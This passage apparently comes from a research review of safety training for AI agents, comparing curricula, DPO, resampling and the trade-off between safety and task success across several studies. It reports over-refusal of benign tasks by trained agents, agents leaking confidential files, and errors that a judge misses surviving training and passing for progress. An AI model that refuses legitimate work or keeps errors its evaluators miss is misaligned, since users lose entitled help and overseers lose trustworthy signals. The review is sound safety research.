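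*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, FATE, by Yin, Li and Wang. FATE turns the agent's failures into corrected examples and filters them for security, usefulness, over-refusal and trajectory validity.

### Do the remaining errors become subtler?

The evidence that an agent's errors become subtler during training is weak. Agarwal and colleagues found that their judge ordered trajectories more consistently as training went on, though subtler errors should make consistent ordering harder. This doesn't rule out subtler errors, because consistency could also rise if the agent's behaviour became more predictable.

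Lee and colleagues detected 853 violations while collecting data, and 585 of them (69%) appeared only in the final state of the environment, like the sink left running. After training, 9 of the agent's 10 unsafe completions left such a hazard behind. But if the true share were still 69%, at least 9 of 10 would do so by chance about 13% of the time. The two shares are also only roughly comparable, because the first is of violations and the second is of whole runs. And a hazard like a running sink isn't necessarily hard to notice.

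In *SafeEvolve*, the skill collection grew from 26 to 47 entries. Most additions dealt with particular tasks or common mistakes, while the number of general skills stayed the same. Later edits covered details such as ambiguous booking numbers and missing tool arguments. The remaining problems may therefore have become more specific, but many concern completing a task rather than acting safely.

Errors could also become subtler because training can't correct errors that the judge misses. If the judge rates C's warning as sufficient, C ties with the corrected trajectory and training doesn't discourage it. Blatant errors would then disappear while C remained, and a developer who looked only at the mix of errors might take this for progress. Checking who received the file would show whether the agent had become safer or had kept only the errors that the judge misses.

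Training on new attempts doesn't guarantee better results either. Mao and colleagues compared DPO with plain reinforcement learning on two models of about 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning gave higher harm scores than DPO on AgentHarm (0.64 vs. 0.55 on one model and 0.57 vs. 0.19 on the other). It also completed fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs can contain malicious instructions. The full method was much safer than both, so its advantage can't come from new attempts alone. The stored skills and the initial imitation training probably contributed a lot.

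An agent also gets little practice at avoiding errors it almost never makes. *SafeEvolve* runs 200 updates with 256 attempts each, or 51,200 in total. If the agent publishes a confidential file once in 10,000 attempts, training will include about five cases. That may be too few to keep such errors rare in unfamiliar situations.

### Do early safety lessons last?

A curriculum that stops using blatant examples relies on the agent remembering them. Plaut's experiments on later helpfulness training give some indirect evidence on whether agents do. The table shows average scores for four models at $\beta = 0.1$, calculated from the published results. Both scales run from 0 to 3.

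| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 1.70 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives as

$$
\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)},
$$

where $S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training and $S,H$ for the two in that order. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means that it had no effect on safety. The averages in the table give 82%. Plaut instead calculates the value for each model and averages the results, which gives 84%. The individual models range from 64% to 105%.

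Teaching a skill first did not generally preserve it. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% of its gain survived safety training, or 11% at $\beta = 0.05$. The agents ended up with similar safety scores in either order. What they learned in each stage seems to have mattered more than the order of the stages.

The helpfulness stage may also have been too weak to properly test whether agents forget their safety training. On its own, it barely changed the average helpfulness score, from 2.22 to 2.21, though it raised the safety-trained agents' score from 1.69 to 1.83. Plaut considers it unlikely that safety persisted because the helpfulness training was ineffective, but has not ruled it out.

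Kang and colleagues report similar retention in agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. They first trained an agent on a mix of ordinary tasks, tasks with avoidable hazards, and refusals, then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks that the agent avoided fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

These results make it more plausible that an agent would retain what it learned from blatant cases after a later stage of training on near misses. The two stages would also have more in common than safety and helpfulness do. Training on C still teaches the agent to keep files from people who shouldn't see them, which should reinforce what it learned from A.

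But neither experiment tests this. In both, the first stage included a range of safety cases. An agent trained first on blatant cases alone might learn narrower lessons and forget them more easily. The results also combine all kinds of violation, so a drop in subtle errors could hide a return of blatant ones. Training on near misses can also interfere with earlier lessons, for instance if likelihood displacement makes the agent less likely to ask questions at all.

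Even if the agent retained everything it learned from the blatant cases, the developer would still need evidence that starting with them helps it learn the near misses to justify a curriculum.

### Between a curriculum and mixed training

Three compromises could keep some benefits of an easy start without dropping the blatant cases. One is a growing pool, which starts with blatant violations and adds near misses while keeping the old pairs. HPL introduces the action groups in its grid this way and had higher task success than mixed training. For safety, the sampler should also draw near misses more often to make up for their shorter time in the pool.

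A second option is to reserve a fixed share of every batch for blatant cases. Suppose a batch contains 4 blatant pairs with margins of 4 and 28 near misses with margins of 0.2. The blatant pairs make up only about 0.6% of the total DPO weight, so they hardly affect the update. If the agent starts to forget them and their margins fall to −1, their share rises to about 19%. The reserved pairs therefore help protect against forgetting, and their main drawback is the computing time they take up.

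Updating the reference model weakens this arrangement because it resets all 32 margins to 0. The four blatant pairs then have 12.5% of the weight, even if the agent has already mastered them. A developer could include fewer blatant pairs for a while after an update.

On chat data, performance declined when sorted training reached the hardest examples, even with random pairs filling part of each batch. The test measured answer quality, so it doesn't show whether reserving part of each batch for pairs with blatant violations would keep those violations from returning.

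The third option is to resample, or collect new pairs from the current agent between rounds of training. Lee and colleagues collected their pairs only once, and longer training on them made the agent worse. The share of tasks completed safely fell from 28.1% after 30 updates to 16.1% after 50 and 3.4% after 150. Task success fell from 59.4% to 31.0% between updates 30 and 150. New pairs might have helped, but stopping early was simpler. These figures come from one training run and 32 tasks. Lee and colleagues also used those tasks to choose the best checkpoint, so the peak may be partly luck.

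Collecting a second round of *SafeBranch* trajectories would take about 22 times as much GPU time as training did. The first round took 64.2 GPU hours, compared with 2.9 for training, and correcting and filtering the trajectories took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o. A second round would probably also yield fewer pairs per episode, because a safer agent commits fewer violations.

Kang and colleagues use a form of adaptation in reinforcement learning that takes less compute. They leave a task out of an update if all attempts at it earn the same reward. This removes tasks that are currently too easy or too hard, and a task can return when the agent's results start to vary. They apply the rule to ordinary tasks, but it could also work with a safety reward.

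### Near misses and over-refusal

Training on near misses particularly risks over-refusal, because the unsafe act closely resembles a legitimate one. If every mailing list in the training data includes an outsider, the agent could learn to question the employee whenever a task involves one. If only one list in fifty includes an outsider in practice, the agent would ask 49 unnecessary questions for every useful one. Blatant violations carry less of this risk, since hardly any office task requires putting the payroll on a public link.

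The developer can fix this by adding a matching safe example, which is the same budget task with no contractor on the list. In the chosen run, the agent checks the list and sends the file, while in the rejected run it checks the list and stops to ask. To do well on both tasks, the agent has to look at who is on the list. In a curriculum, these matching examples should enter training with the near misses. Otherwise, the last stage could teach the agent to stop whenever a task resembles a dangerous one.

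Kang and colleagues automatically create hazardous versions of ordinary computer tasks by adding a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, without changing the user's instruction or the test for success. A safe way to finish the task always remains, so refusing is not the best answer. In their experiments, refusal examples accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks. Examples of avoiding the hazard and finishing the task preserved more task success at a similar level of safety.

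Plaut's scoring method can also encourage refusal. An agent that refuses a task outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so a refusal can be the chosen trajectory in a safety pair even when the request is legitimate. Plaut also built pairs from the average of the two scores, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the resulting agents scored only 1.97 for safety and 1.71 for helpfulness. These data sets were much smaller, with 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, which may partly explain the poor result.

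The next table compares results before and after safety training. The benchmarks differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. A dash means the main results include no separate refusal rate for benign tasks.

| Pipeline and model | Safety | Task performance | Refusal of benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, average of four models | Safety score 1.35 → 2.18 | Helpfulness score 2.22 → 1.69 | – |
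| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 32B | Safe completion 3.1% → 28.1% | Completion 65.6% → 59.4% | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Harm score 0.18 → 0.09 | Completion 90% → 84% | 13% → 15% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Harm score 0.09 → 0.08 | Completion 44% → 85% | 13% → 23% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Phi-4 | Harm score 0.06 → 0.09 | Completion 78% → 91% | 43% → 19% |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B | Harm score 0.56 → 0.12 | Benign-task score 0.83 → 0.71 | – |
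| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Harm score 0.35 → 0.15 | Benign-task score 0.44 → 0.63 | – |

The side effects of MOSAIC training depend heavily on the starting model. Phi-4 refused 43% of benign tasks before training and 19% afterwards, but its harm score rose slightly. Qwen3 completed far more ordinary tasks because it no longer got stuck in long reasoning, but it also refused more benign ones. MOSAIC's training data include harmful tasks, benign tasks, and tasks that an agent can do either safely or unsafely, but this mixture did not prevent over-refusal in every model.

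*SafeEvolve* improved both safety and benign performance on one model but lowered benign performance on the other. Mao and colleagues found that, with new skills, agents more often completed the user's task after recognising a malicious instruction. Slightly more runs were also safe but incomplete.

Lee and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their training pairs and main test used only tasks with a safety hazard. Task success fell by about six points, and the agent did not finish the task in 13 of the 23 runs without a safe completion. A test on the same household tasks with the hazards removed would show how much of this came from unnecessary caution.
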